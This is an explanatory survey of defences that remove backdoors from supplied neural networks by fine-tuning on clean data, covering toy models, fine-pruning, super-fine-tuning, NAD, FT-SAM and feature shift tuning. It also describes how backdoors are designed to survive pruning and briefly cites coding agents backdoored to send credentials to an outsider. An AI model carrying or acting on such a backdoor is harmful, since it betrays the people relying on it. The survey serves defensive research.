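# Removing backdoors from a supplied neural network by fine-tuning and robust training on clean data

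## A client with clean data and a model it did not train

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network works normally on all other inputs. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, date the first demonstrations to 2017. Early work concerned image classifiers, but later work also covers language models that act as agents. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied coding agents that send a file of credentials to an outsider after reading a certain comment in the code.

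A client who receives such a network can try to remove the backdoor by training the network further. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on clean data, meaning correctly labelled examples without the trigger. Robust training also uses clean data, but trains on the worst case within a set of small changes to the inputs or to the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Neither method requires anyone to know the trigger, which makes both appealing but also causes most of their difficulties.

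*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the situation with a bank. The bank wants a classifier that takes an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount and decides whether to approve the loan. Training one takes computing power and expertise, so the bank hires a supplier, then checks the finished network's accuracy on applications it has held back. This check makes it hard for the supplier to lie about average accuracy, but random spot checks almost never hit rare inputs. A dishonest supplier can build the network so that a tiny change to an application, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, always produces an approval, and can then sell that change to applicants whom the bank would refuse.

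More testing may not help the bank, since Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test. The bank could instead treat the network as suspect and try to repair it without first determining whether it has a backdoor. They describe the hope that a few rounds of further training would disrupt an undetectable backdoor, with much less computation than training a network from scratch.

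### What the client has and what it lacks

The client here is the bank. It has the network's weights and can change them, which Guo and colleagues call the white-box case. A customer who can only send queries to a model on someone else's server cannot fine-tune it. The client also has some computing power and some clean data. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Selective Amnesia* that the clean data is a realistic assumption, because people who use a supplied model usually have test data to evaluate it. For image classifiers, that data may be a public benchmark such as ImageNet, whose published checksums let a user confirm that nobody has altered the files. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, add that a client can buy data, generate it with another model, collect it online, or filter a dirty set. These sources are not equally safe, since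 data from the open internet may contain poisoned examples. Zhu and colleagues also require that the clean data resemble the inputs the network will meet in use.

The client does not know whether the network has a backdoor, what the trigger would be or what behaviour it would set off, and it has no example of a triggered input. Zhu and colleagues call removal under these conditions "blind". The client has to apply the removal method to every network it receives, which can reduce ordinary accuracy even when there is no backdoor to remove.

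A client with clean data usually has too little of it to train its own network. Experiments often give the client 5% of the original training set, and a network trained from scratch on that much data will normally be much worse than the supplied one. The experiments in *TARE* (2026) show that the amount of clean data also affects how much a defence appears to reduce accuracy. Training from scratch also takes more computing. Even on MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits, Zhu and colleagues report that their removal method ran about 30 times faster than training from scratch. The gap is much larger for large language models. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Cursor, a company that built its coding model Composer 2 on top of Kimi K2.5, another developer's model. A company in that position wants to keep nearly everything the model learned in the supplier's training.

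The client faces a different problem when it trains the network itself on data that a stranger may have poisoned. Guo and colleagues call this partial control, because the attacker influences the data but someone else runs the training. When the supplier runs the training, the attacker has full control. A client that runs the training can inspect the examples and watch the network learn them. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) used this access in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. They observed that networks learn poisoned examples much faster than clean ones, so they set aside the examples whose loss fell first and later trained the network to unlearn them. A client that receives a finished network sees neither the training nor the poisoned examples, and its supplier could choose the training procedure as well as the data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes backdoor poisoning through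 data from the poisoning of supplied models, and calls the design of models that withstand the latter "a critical open problem".

### Measuring a backdoor

Three numbers describe most experiments. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carried the trigger when the supplier planted the backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the network gets right. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the network does what the attacker wants.

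Suppose the supplier trains the loan classifier on 20,000 applications and puts the trigger in 200 of them, all labelled "approve", for a poisoning rate of 1%. The bank tests the network on 1,000 ordinary applications, and it classifies 920 correctly, a clean accuracy of 92%. Someone who knows the trigger then adds it to 400 applications that deserve refusal, and the network approves 388 of them, an attack success rate of 97%. As in Guo and colleagues' definition, this last rate excludes applications that deserve approval, because the network would approve most of them even without the trigger.

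The bank can measure clean accuracy but not the attack success rate. Measuring that requires the trigger, so only researchers who planted the backdoor themselves can do it. The right target for the attack success rate is also not always zero. If a network without a backdoor wrongly approves 8% of bad applications, it will approve roughly 8% of them with a meaningless mark added, and a repaired network that does the same has lost its backdoor.

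An attacker can implant a backdoor by poisoning a small share of the training data. In tests by Li and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, four of six attacks reached nearly 100% success at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Backdoors also barely affect ordinary performance. Guo and colleagues cite an early attack on MNIST with a success rate above 99% that reduced clean accuracy by 0.17%, a drop no client would notice, though its poisoning rate was 10%.

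### The loss that the client cannot compute

Training changes the weights so as to reduce a loss. Write θ for all the weights together, f(x) for the network's output on input x, and ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss, a number that is large when the output fits the label y badly. Let T(x) be the input x with the trigger added. The client would like to minimise

average of ℓ(f(x), y) + average of ℓ(f(T(x)), y),

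with both averages over clean examples and their correct labels. The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary inputs. The second rewards correct answers on triggered inputs, so a network that makes it small has learned to ignore the trigger.

The client can compute the first term. For the second it has x and y but not T, so it can neither evaluate the term nor work out which change of weights would reduce it. Wei and colleagues write the ideal slightly differently. They subtract the loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's label, which pushes the network away from the attacker's answer. Any other answer satisfies their version, including a wrong one, whereas only the right answer satisfies the version above. The difference hardly matters with two classes, and the client cannot compute either version without T.

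Plain fine-tuning therefore minimises only the first term, and the second may or may not fall. A well-made backdoored network already has a low loss on clean data, which is how it passed the bank's test. Zhu and colleagues point out that further training on clean data hardly changes the weights because the loss is already small, so whatever the weights store about the trigger remains.

### A toy model that never forgets

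In the worst case clean training leaves the backdoor exactly as it found it. Suppose the loan classifier computes

score = w·x + v·t

and approves when the score is positive. Here x is the list of ordinary attributes and w the list of their weights; w·x multiplies each attribute by its weight and adds up the results. The input t is one more field, which is blank on every genuine application, so t = 0 throughout the clean data. The supplier trained on some applications with t = 1 and the label "approve", and v ended up at 10. An applicant with w·x = −4 gets a refusal. The same applicant with t = 1 scores 6 and gets the loan.

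The bank fine-tunes the model with gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. By the chain rule, the gradient for v is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score, times t. Since t is 0 on every clean example, the gradient for v is also 0, and v does not change, however large the clean data set is.

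Weight decay, a common part of training, does change v, because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever the data. With a learning rate (the factor that sets the size of each step) of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies v by 1 − 0.01 × 0.0005 = 0.999995. After 10,000 steps, v has fallen by about 5%, to about 9.5, and the applicant with the trigger still scores about 5.5. If clean training holds w·x at −4, the bank needs about 183,000 steps before v drops below 4 and the trigger stops working.

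The theory behind this example comes from *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021), which considers linear classifiers whose clean data occupy only some directions in the input space, and a trigger that points in an unused direction. A learner that minimises its training error will then, with high probability, learn both the true rule and the backdoor. The poisoned examples can be a vanishing share of the training set, provided their absolute number is large enough. If the space has many more dimensions than the data use, the attacker does not need to know which directions are unused, because a random one will usually work. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes an attack that needs only one poisoned example, if that example is strong enough.

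Those proofs are about planting a backdoor, but the same geometry applies to removing one. In a linear model, the gradient on a clean example is a multiple of that example, so gradient updates on clean data change the weights only in directions that the data occupy. The part of the weights that responds to the trigger lies outside those directions, so the updates leave it unchanged. Unused directions are easy to find in practice. The corner pixels of scanned digits are almost always blank, and many business datasets have a field with the same value in every row.

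### Why real networks can still forget

If deep networks worked like the toy model, nobody would bother with fine-tuning. They differ in that the signal from a trigger passes through many of the same weights as the signal from everything else. A small change to the toy model brings this out. Let

score = u·(w·x + v·t),

where u is a weight that both parts share. The gradient for v on clean data is still zero. The gradient for u generally is not, because it contains w·x, and the trigger now adds u·v to the score instead of v. So clean training can alter the backdoor without touching v.

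Training on clean data can lower or raise the trigger's contribution. If u = 1 and v = 10, the contribution starts at 10. It falls to 5 if training halves u and doubles w, and rises to 20 if training doubles u and halves w. Both changes leave every clean score the same, so the loss on clean data is identical.

When a neural network learns a second task, it overwrites weights that the first one relied on, a long-standing problem in machine learning called catastrophic forgetting. Zhu and colleagues tried to use this effect to remove backdoors. Whether ordinary training on clean data is enough to make a network forget its backdoor depends on how the clean task and the backdoor task each change the shared weights, which a short calculation makes precise.

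Write C(θ) for the average loss on clean data and B(θ) for the backdoor loss, the average loss on triggered inputs when the label is the attacker's. A low B means a strong backdoor. The client wants B to rise, although with more than two classes a high B does not guarantee correct answers. One step of clean training with learning rate η moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇C, where ∇C is the list of gradients of C for all the weights. For a small step, B changes by its own gradient times the movement:

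change in B ≈ −η ∇B·∇C.

The inner product ∇B·∇C multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is negative, clean steps raise the backdoor loss and begin to weaken the backdoor. If it is positive, they strengthen the backdoor, and if it is zero, they don't change it, to this order of approximation. In the first toy model, v contributes nothing to the sum, and w contributes almost nothing once the clean loss is near its minimum.

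Zhan and colleagues, who use this formula, measured the sign in three Qwen coding models with about 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After an ordinary planting procedure, the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient was negative in all three, between −0.079 and −0.135. Clean training should therefore erode these backdoors, and 3,000 steps of fine-tuning did reduce the attack success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%.

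The sign varies. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues measured the angle between the two gradients for more than a dozen attacks on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. At the end of training, the angle was about 79° for BadNets, which uses a small patch as its trigger, and about 43° for Composite, which uses a combination of ordinary image features. An angle below 90° means a positive inner product. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a clean step slightly strengthens both backdoors, Composite more than BadNets if the gradients are the same size. Zhang and colleagues, however, treat any angle of about 70° or more as practically a right angle. They also prove, for a simplified linear description of the network, that the output on triggered inputs does not change if clean training moves the weights at right angles to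 that output's gradient.

BadNets was among the easiest backdoors to remove in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, although this suggests it should be hard. Four removal methods each cut its success rate on CIFAR-10 to below 4%, while Composite still worked on more than half of its triggered inputs after each of the four. The likely explanation is that these methods don't only take gradient steps on clean data, but also cut out parts of the network or deliberately overwrite what it has learned. Clean gradients don't affect a backdoor that shares little with the main task, but such a backdoor is easier to remove without damaging the rest of the network. Composite relies on features that the classifier needs for its main task.

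The formula describes only one small step, and both gradients change as training goes on. It also describes the loss rather than the attack success rate, which counts only final answers. The backdoor loss can rise for a long time before the network changes its answer on any triggered input. If the supplier trained the backdoor thoroughly, ∇B may be close to zero, as Wei and colleagues assume in their analysis. The first-order term is then also close to zero, and the outcome depends on how the backdoor loss curves as the weights move further away.

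The client cannot compute ∇B without triggered inputs. It can move the weights further or in another direction by raising the learning rate, training for longer or changing what it trains on, but it cannot determine from its clean data whether any of these changes weakened the backdoor.

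## Fine-pruning and the dispute over plain fine-tuning

Real networks contain neurons that resemble the unused input in the toy model. They output almost nothing on clean inputs but respond strongly to the trigger. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tried to remove backdoors by pruning these neurons. They reproduced three earlier attacks, each on a different convolutional network.

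The first network, DeepID, recognised the faces of 1,283 people, and a particular pair of sunglasses made it identify any wearer as one person chosen by the attacker. The second, AlexNet, recognised spoken digits, and a noise pattern made it label each digit as the next one up. The third, Faster R-CNN, sorted traffic signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs, and a sticky note on a sign made it misclassify the sign. Any error on a marked sign counts as a success for the attacker, so the success rate for signs is the relative fall in accuracy when the note is present.

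### Pruning the idle neurons

To prune a network, the client runs clean validation inputs through it and records each neuron's average output. The client then removes neurons from the last convolutional layer one by one, starting with the least active, and measures clean accuracy after each removal. Pruning stops once accuracy has dropped by more than a set amount, which was 4% in these experiments.

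The first neurons pruned respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changes nothing. The next ones respond only to the trigger, so removing them disables the backdoor. After that, the client removes neurons that the main task needs. In all three networks, the attack success rate fell sharply at some point between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons pruned, while clean accuracy was still close to its original level. The client cannot observe that drop, so the stopping rule uses clean accuracy. Pruning alone reduced the attack success rate to 0% for the face network, 13% for the speech network and 35% for the sign network.

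A supplier who expects pruning can design a backdoor to resist it. Liu and colleagues built networks in which the clean task and the backdoor shared the same neurons, while the remaining neurons were inactive decoys. Pruning removed the decoys first. On the face network, the backdoor kept working until clean accuracy was below 23%. On the speech network, pruning enough to lower attack success to 13% reduced accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for a backdoor not designed to resist pruning.

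Some backdoors do not depend on idle neurons even without such preparation. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. The attack is clean-label, meaning that the poisoned examples keep their correct labels. Pruning that reduced clean accuracy by up to 4 points lowered attack success by at most 28 points (standard error 27 points), and in three cases did not lower it at all. The network had learned the trigger with neurons that it also used for clean inputs.

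### Why Liu and colleagues did not trust fine-tuning alone

Fine-pruning adds a second step, in which the client fine-tunes the pruned network on clean data. The table gives attack success and then clean accuracy, both in percent.

| Task and attack | As supplied | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary attack | 100 / 97.8 | 0 / 97.8 | 0 / 97.8 |
| Faces, pruning-aware attack | 99.8 / 97.4 | 0 / 97.8 | 0 / 97.7 |
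| Speech, ordinary attack | 77.0 / 99.0 | 43.5 / 99.0 | 2.0 / 98.8 |
| Speech, pruning-aware attack | 78.0 / 98.8 | 52.0 / 98.8 | 0 / 98.6 |
| Signs, ordinary attack | 99.1 / 84.9 | 92.1 / 85.7 | 28.8 / 87.3 |
| Signs, pruning-aware attack | 89.9 / 82.0 | 41.9 / 87.2 | 36.6 / 87.4 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the weakness of fine-tuning to neurons that stay idle on clean data and so get no gradient. These networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. A neuron that outputs zero on every clean example passes no error signal back, so its incoming weights get no gradient. Its outgoing weights get none either, for the same reason as v in the toy model. Pruning removes these idle neurons. If the supplier tries to escape pruning by moving the backdoor into neurons that clean data activates, fine-tuning can change them.

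The table fits this account only in part. Fine-tuning alone completely removed the ordinary face backdoor, even though that backdoor relied on idle neurons. Fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, so perhaps the sunglasses no longer activated those neurons. The account also implies that fine-tuning should do better against the pruning-aware attack. It did on traffic signs, but it did slightly worse on speech. The practical result is better supported than the explanation. Fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning in every row and never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points. On traffic signs, however, the attack still had a success rate of 28.8%, which means that the repaired network classified only about 62% of the marked signs correctly.

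Liu and colleagues did not guarantee that fine-pruning would remove a backdoor, since a supplier might find weights from which clean training settles into a nearby minimum that still contains it. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, because enough noise would amount to training from scratch, but did not say how much noise a client would need.

### Super-fine-tuning

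A high learning rate also moves the weights away from the supplier's values. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) argued that a client who fine-tunes with the right learning rates needs no pruning or other additions. They tested image classifiers in three settings, with a poisoning rate of 10%.

In the encoder setting, the client receives a network that turns images into lists of features, then trains a classifier on top of it for its own task. In one test, the backdoor worked 99.8% of the time when the client left the encoder fixed. When the client trained the encoder too, the backdoor's success rate fell to 12.7% after one pass through the data.

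In the transfer setting, the client receives a classifier for one task, replaces its last layer and trains it on another. Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the backdoors here, though BadNets still had a success rate of 22.1% after 100 epochs on CIFAR-10.

In the standalone setting, the client uses the classifier for the task it was built for, as the bank does with its loan model. Ordinary fine-tuning did badly in this setting. After 100 epochs of it on CIFAR-10, the Blended attack, whose trigger is a faint pattern across the whole image, still succeeded 97.8% of the time.

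So Sha and colleagues agree with Liu and colleagues that ordinary fine-tuning is unreliable in the bank's situation. The results probably differ between settings because the clean loss starts high on a new task and low for a standalone classifier. A high loss produces large gradients, which move the shared weights a long way.

The claim in the title therefore depends, for the standalone setting, on a method that Sha and colleagues call super-fine-tuning, which changes only the learning rate. For the first ten epochs or so, the rate repeatedly rises linearly from 0.0003 to 0.1 and falls back. After that, it cycles between 0.0003 and 0.001. The high rates are meant to make the network forget the trigger, and the low rates to preserve or restore its accuracy on clean inputs.

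On CIFAR-10, super-fine-tuning cut the success rate of the Blended attack from 99.8% to 8.1%, with clean accuracy of about 93.7%. BadNets started at 95.4%, and the paper variously reports its final rate as 0.9%, 6.9% and 7.3%. Success rates for the other three attacks also fell greatly. On a CIFAR-100 network with a BadNets backdoor, super-fine-tuning took 0.147 GPU-hours, compared with 0.997 for Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for possible triggers.

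By default, Sha and colleagues fine-tuned on a clean copy of the entire training set, which is far more clean data than most clients have. A client with that much data could train its own network, so super-fine-tuning would only save it time. With 20% of the data, the method still reduced the Blended attack's success rate to 4.4%, but with 10% the attack succeeded 95.4% of the time. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 made removal work with 10% as well. On CIFAR-100, this change reduced Blended's success rate from 98.8% to 0.4%.

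In the Blended test on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data, the higher peak lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. A client that chose the peak by clean accuracy would therefore pick 0.1 and keep the backdoor.

Sha and colleagues also tested whether the repair makes a network more vulnerable to two further attacks. The first was membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given example was in the training set. The attacker's accuracy on the BadNets network fell from 61.8% to 56.9%, where guessing gives 50%, although more training on the same examples might be expected to raise it. The second was planting the same backdoor again. An attacker with access to the repaired weights needed two epochs to bring BadNets back to 93.5%, compared with seven for a similar result on a network that had never had a backdoor. Most of the other defences they tested had the same weakness.

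### A fine-tuned copy as teacher

*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) keeps fine-tuning but changes what the network learns from. It first fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network on a clean 5% of the training data. The backdoor is usually weaker in this copy, which becomes the teacher and stays fixed. The original network, the student, then trains on the same clean data, with an extra penalty for responding to different parts of an image than the teacher does.

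The penalty uses attention maps. A layer of an image network produces many channels, each a small grid of numbers. Squaring every number and adding up the grids gives one map of where in the image the layer responds most. If a_T and a_S are the teacher's and the student's maps for the same image, the student minimises

clean loss + β × sum over layers of ‖ a_T/‖a_T‖ − a_S/‖a_S‖ ‖.

Dividing each map by its length ‖a‖ means only its shape matters, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The method (NAD) needs only a few epochs. If the student trains for too long, it matches its imperfect teacher too closely and the backdoor partly returns.

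Li and colleagues compared NAD with fine-tuning and fine-pruning on six attacks, each of which succeeded at least 95% of the time before any defense. The table shows the attack success rates after each defense, in percent.

| Attack and its trigger | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a corner patch | 17.2 | 99.7 | 4.8 |
| Trojan, a patch computed from the network | 71.8 | 41.0 | 19.6 |
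| Blend, a random pattern over the image | 36.6 | 93.6 | 4.0 |
| CL, a corner patch with correct labels | 75.1 | 29.9 | 9.2 |
| SIG, faint stripes | 9.2 | 74.3 | 2.5 |
| Refool, a reflection | 14.4 | 63.5 | 3.2 |
| Average | 37.4 | 67.0 | 7.2 |

Each method lowered average clean accuracy from 83.5% to between 80.5% and 80.8%. Fine-pruning did worse than plain fine-tuning on four of the six attacks, the reverse of the 2018 result. Li and colleagues suspect this is because the network was small. Its last convolutional layer had few neurons, which clean and backdoor behaviour would have had to share, so pruning could not have separated the two.

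They also offer a reason why NAD can reach neurons that fine-tuning misses. The map adds up all the channels, so the penalty can send a gradient even to neurons that clean images hardly activate. Against BadNets, matching the maps cut attack success to 3.8%, while matching the raw channel values left it at 98.4%. The explanation can hold for neurons that respond weakly, but not for a neuron whose output is exactly zero, because the derivative of a square is zero at zero.

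The averages probably overstate NAD's performance somewhat, because Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack, which a client cannot do. For practical use, they advise raising β until clean accuracy drops below an acceptable level, which requires no trigger. NAD also seems sensitive to the setup. When Sha and colleagues compared seven defences on their own networks, only super-fine-tuning and Neural Cleanse worked against Blended on CIFAR-10.

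### Learning rate, data and type of attack

Plain fine-tuning gives different results even against the same attack. In the NAD experiments, it reduced the Blend attack's success rate to 36.6%. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) reports a rate of 82.2% after plain fine-tuning. Both used the same image dataset, 5% clean data and a 10% poisoning rate, but their networks and training details differed.

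The learning rate probably explains much of the disagreement. When Sha and colleagues fine-tuned at a constant rate, a rate of 0.0001 left the backdoors working after 100 epochs, 0.001 erased them gradually, and 0.1 erased them within one epoch but lowered clean accuracy. Li and colleagues started at 0.1, which may be why plain fine-tuning did fairly well in their tests.

With little clean data, the learning rate cannot be raised as far. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) describes a defence whose last step is fine-tuning on 5% clean data. A learning rate of 0.001 in that step gave the best clean accuracy but failed against Blended and one other attack. A rate of 0.1 badly damaged clean accuracy, and 0.01 was the best compromise.

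Text classifiers behave similarly. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), two older backdoors in the language model BERT fell below 50% success after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00007, slightly above the usual range. A third, designed to withstand fine-tuning, survived until the learning rate was too high for the model to learn its task.

There is also a proof that enough clean training removes a backdoor, and that a large initial learning rate speeds this up. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, assume strongly convex losses, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. The distance between the poisoned weights and the best clean weights is then at most

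αG / (ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_b),

where α is the poisoning rate, G is the size of the backdoor loss's gradient at the clean minimum, and σ_p and σ_b are the smallest curvatures of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. Clean training leads to the clean minimum, and the backdoor is gone when it gets there.

The proof relies heavily on this assumption. In the toy model, the clean loss is completely flat in the direction of v, so it has no single minimum. Weight decay adds only slight curvature, so it removes the backdoor very slowly. The bound also grows with the poisoning rate, which suggests that heavier poisoning takes longer to undo. But Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* that plain fine-tuning of deep networks fails at the lower rates. In the experiments accompanying the proof, backdoors did fade over repeated updates, but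 each update used images that had drifted further from the originals, so the network always had something new to learn, as in the transfer setting.

More clean data helps, though sometimes the client needs an impractical amount. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that fine-tuning required about 40% of the clean training set, or 512,466 images, to remove one backdoor from an ImageNet classifier without losing more than 2% accuracy. Clean data alone is also not sufficient. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on all the clean examples they had, the backdoor loss stayed low for most attacks, except BadNets. Less data also means fewer gradient steps per epoch, so comparing dataset sizes at a fixed number of epochs does not separate the effect of the data from the effect of the amount of training.

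Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor also depends on how the supplier planted it. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) compares three backdoors in a German traffic sign classifier that a client fine-tunes on Belgian signs. The BadNets backdoor faded slowly, while one that the attacker had written into the weights by hand disappeared after one epoch. The third survived because it was part of the network's structure, and fine-tuning changes only the weights.

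### Path planners

Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers, but Xiong and Jagannathan (2024), in *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations*, studied networks that help a robot find a route across a map. The trigger was a small mark on the map that made the planner produce a route of the attacker's choosing, such as one that visits certain places. They tested two kinds of planner, one in which the network proposes the next position and one in which it estimates which positions are worth exploring. For each kind, they planted the backdoor both by poisoning the data and by changing the training loss.

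Before fine-tuning, the backdoors that Xiong and Jagannathan tried on the same synthetic maps worked 96% to 99% of the time on average. After they fine-tuned planners containing one of these backdoors on clean data, the trigger still worked in 85.4% to 92.1% of cases. The planners' ordinary routes became slightly shorter, so the training had some effect, but it barely weakened the backdoor. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain this, because the synthetic collection held 95 million training pairs of maps and routes. The results of Sha and colleagues suggest trying a much higher learning rate, but Xiong and Jagannathan report only one form of fine-tuning. They mention that clean and triggered inputs may occupy perpendicular directions inside the network, but they leave the cause open.

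## Fine-tuning methods that push the weights away from the supplied model

A high learning rate moves every weight in the network, and with little clean data it soon lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Four defences published between 2023 and 2025 try to move the weights more selectively. All four are based on the same diagnosis, that the supplied network already fits the clean data, so plain fine-tuning hardly changes the weights on which the backdoor depends. They differ in how they locate those weights and how they move them. Nearly all the evidence comes from small image classifiers.

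### Large weights and FT-SAM

*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* examines individual neurons to find why a backdoor can survive plain fine-tuning. The researchers studied the Blended backdoor that still worked 82% of the time after 100 epochs of plain fine-tuning. They compared the norm of each neuron's weights (the length of the weight vector) before and after fine-tuning in the last convolutional layer, which has 512 neurons. Most norms barely changed.

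They then measured how much each neuron's output changed when they added the trigger to an image, to gauge how strongly the neuron contributes to the backdoor. At the start of fine-tuning, the gradients were tiny for all neurons and no larger for the backdoor neurons. But the neurons that responded most to the trigger also tended to have the largest weights, which a client can see without knowing the trigger it would need to measure the response.

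The resulting method, FT-SAM, adapts sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique that other researchers developed to help networks generalise. Instead of minimising the clean loss C at the current weights θ, it minimises the worst clean loss nearby:

min over θ of max over δ of C(θ + δ), where ‖δ/|θ|‖ ≤ ρ.

Here δ is a change to the weights, δ/|θ| divides each entry of δ by the size of the matching weight, and ρ limits the total. Large weights can therefore change more than small ones. Each training step has two parts. With g for the gradient of C at θ, and all products taken weight by weight, the client computes

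1. δ = ρ θ²g / ‖θg‖, which is approximately the worst allowed change, and
2. θ ← θ − η∇C(θ + δ), which is an ordinary step from θ but with the gradient measured at θ + δ.

Suppose two weights of 2 and 0.5 both have a gradient of 1, and ρ is 0.1. The first part moves them by about 0.194 and 0.012. The larger weight is four times the size of the smaller and moves sixteen times as far. If the clean loss rises steeply after such a move, the second part uses a large gradient, even where the gradient at θ was close to zero.

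The experiments used ten attacks on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%, with 5% clean data. FT-SAM cut the average attack success rate from 95.7% to 2.5%, while plain fine-tuning left it at 38.8%. Plain fine-tuning brought five of the ten attacks to about 11% or less, but four still succeeded more than 65% of the time. LF, whose trigger is a smooth, low-frequency pattern, was the most persistent. Its success rate was 93.9% after plain fine-tuning and 3.8% after FT-SAM. Average clean accuracy after FT-SAM was 92.1%.

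With only 1% clean data, no attack succeeded more than 5% of the time after FT-SAM. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, the average attack success rate fell to 1.2%, but clean accuracy dropped from 56.4% to 52.2%.

The researchers tried simply penalising large weights. This weakened backdoors, but the right penalty strength varied from attack to attack, and removing backdoors completely usually reduced clean accuracy a lot. Letting every weight move by up to the same amount also worked less well than scaling that limit to the weight's size. So size seems to be a useful guide to which weights to disturb, provided the clean loss then determines how they change.

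FT-SAM still depends on gradients from clean data. In the toy loan model, the weight v has a gradient of zero on all clean data. Its entry in δ is therefore zero, and its gradient at θ + δ is also zero, so FT-SAM never changes v, even though v is large. In a deep network, FT-SAM can sometimes change such a weight, because a change to an earlier layer can activate a neuron that was inactive on clean inputs and give its weights a nonzero gradient. The experiments do not show how often this happens.

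### Low poisoning rates and feature shift tuning

Min and colleagues reached a different diagnosis by varying the poisoning rate. They planted four backdoors in a ResNet-18 at rates from 0.5% to 20%, then fine-tuned either the whole network or only the last layer, which turns the rest of the network's features into class scores. Training only the last layer is called linear probing. They chose learning rates that kept clean accuracy at around 92%.

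At poisoning rates of 10% and above, both methods worked, and linear probing brought every attack below 5%. At 1%, both mostly failed.

Min and colleagues explain the result by how well the network's features separate triggered images from genuine images of the attacker's target class. In their two-dimensional plots of the features for the Blended attack, triggered images formed a separate cluster at a 10% poisoning rate but were mixed with the genuine images at 1%. Changing the last layer alone can easily reassign a separate cluster. If triggered images have nearly the same features as genuine ones, no last layer can treat the two differently, so the features themselves have to change.

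Two-dimensional plots like these can mislead, but Min and colleagues also tested the idea directly. They replaced the last layer with random weights, so that the old features no longer led to the old answers. They then trained the whole network in one version, and in the other froze the new last layer and trained only the layers before it. The table shows attack success, in percent, at a 1% poisoning rate.

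| Attack | As supplied | Last layer only | Whole network | New last layer, train all | New last layer, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 16.7 | 3.2 |
| Blended | 98.1 | 99.0 | 82.4 | 61.2 | 8.5 |
| SSBA, a faint pattern that differs for each image | 79.5 | 82.4 | 30.2 | 21.0 | 5.6 |
| LC, with correct labels | 99.2 | 100 | 94.8 | 89.9 | 65.0 |
| Average clean accuracy | 94.7 | 94.2 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 91.8 |

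Freezing the random last layer worked best, which fits the explanation. If that layer can still learn, it may adapt to the old features instead of making the features adapt to it. Freezing it lowered clean accuracy by nearly three points, and the LC attack still succeeded in most cases.

Their final method, feature shift tuning (FST), lets the last layer learn but pushes it away from its old weights. Write W for the last layer's weights and W₀ for the supplier's version. The client starts from a random W and minimises

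C(θ) + α⟨W, W₀⟩, with ‖W‖ = ‖W₀‖.

The inner product ⟨W, W₀⟩ is large when the two sets of weights point in the same direction and most negative when W = −W₀. In that case, the class that used to get the highest score from a given set of features would get the lowest. Without the condition on the length of W, training could keep lowering the penalty just by making W longer. In practice, the client rescales W to its original length after each gradient step.

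FST would remove the backdoor from the toy model, where v is a last-layer weight. Random initialisation immediately replaces v's value of 10, and the penalty pushes v further down even though the clean data give it no gradient. FST is less certain to remove a backdoor in the earlier layers. The clean data determine where the features of clean images must move, but no term in the loss trains the model to classify triggered images correctly. FST therefore works on such a backdoor only if the features of triggered images do not move with those of the target class.

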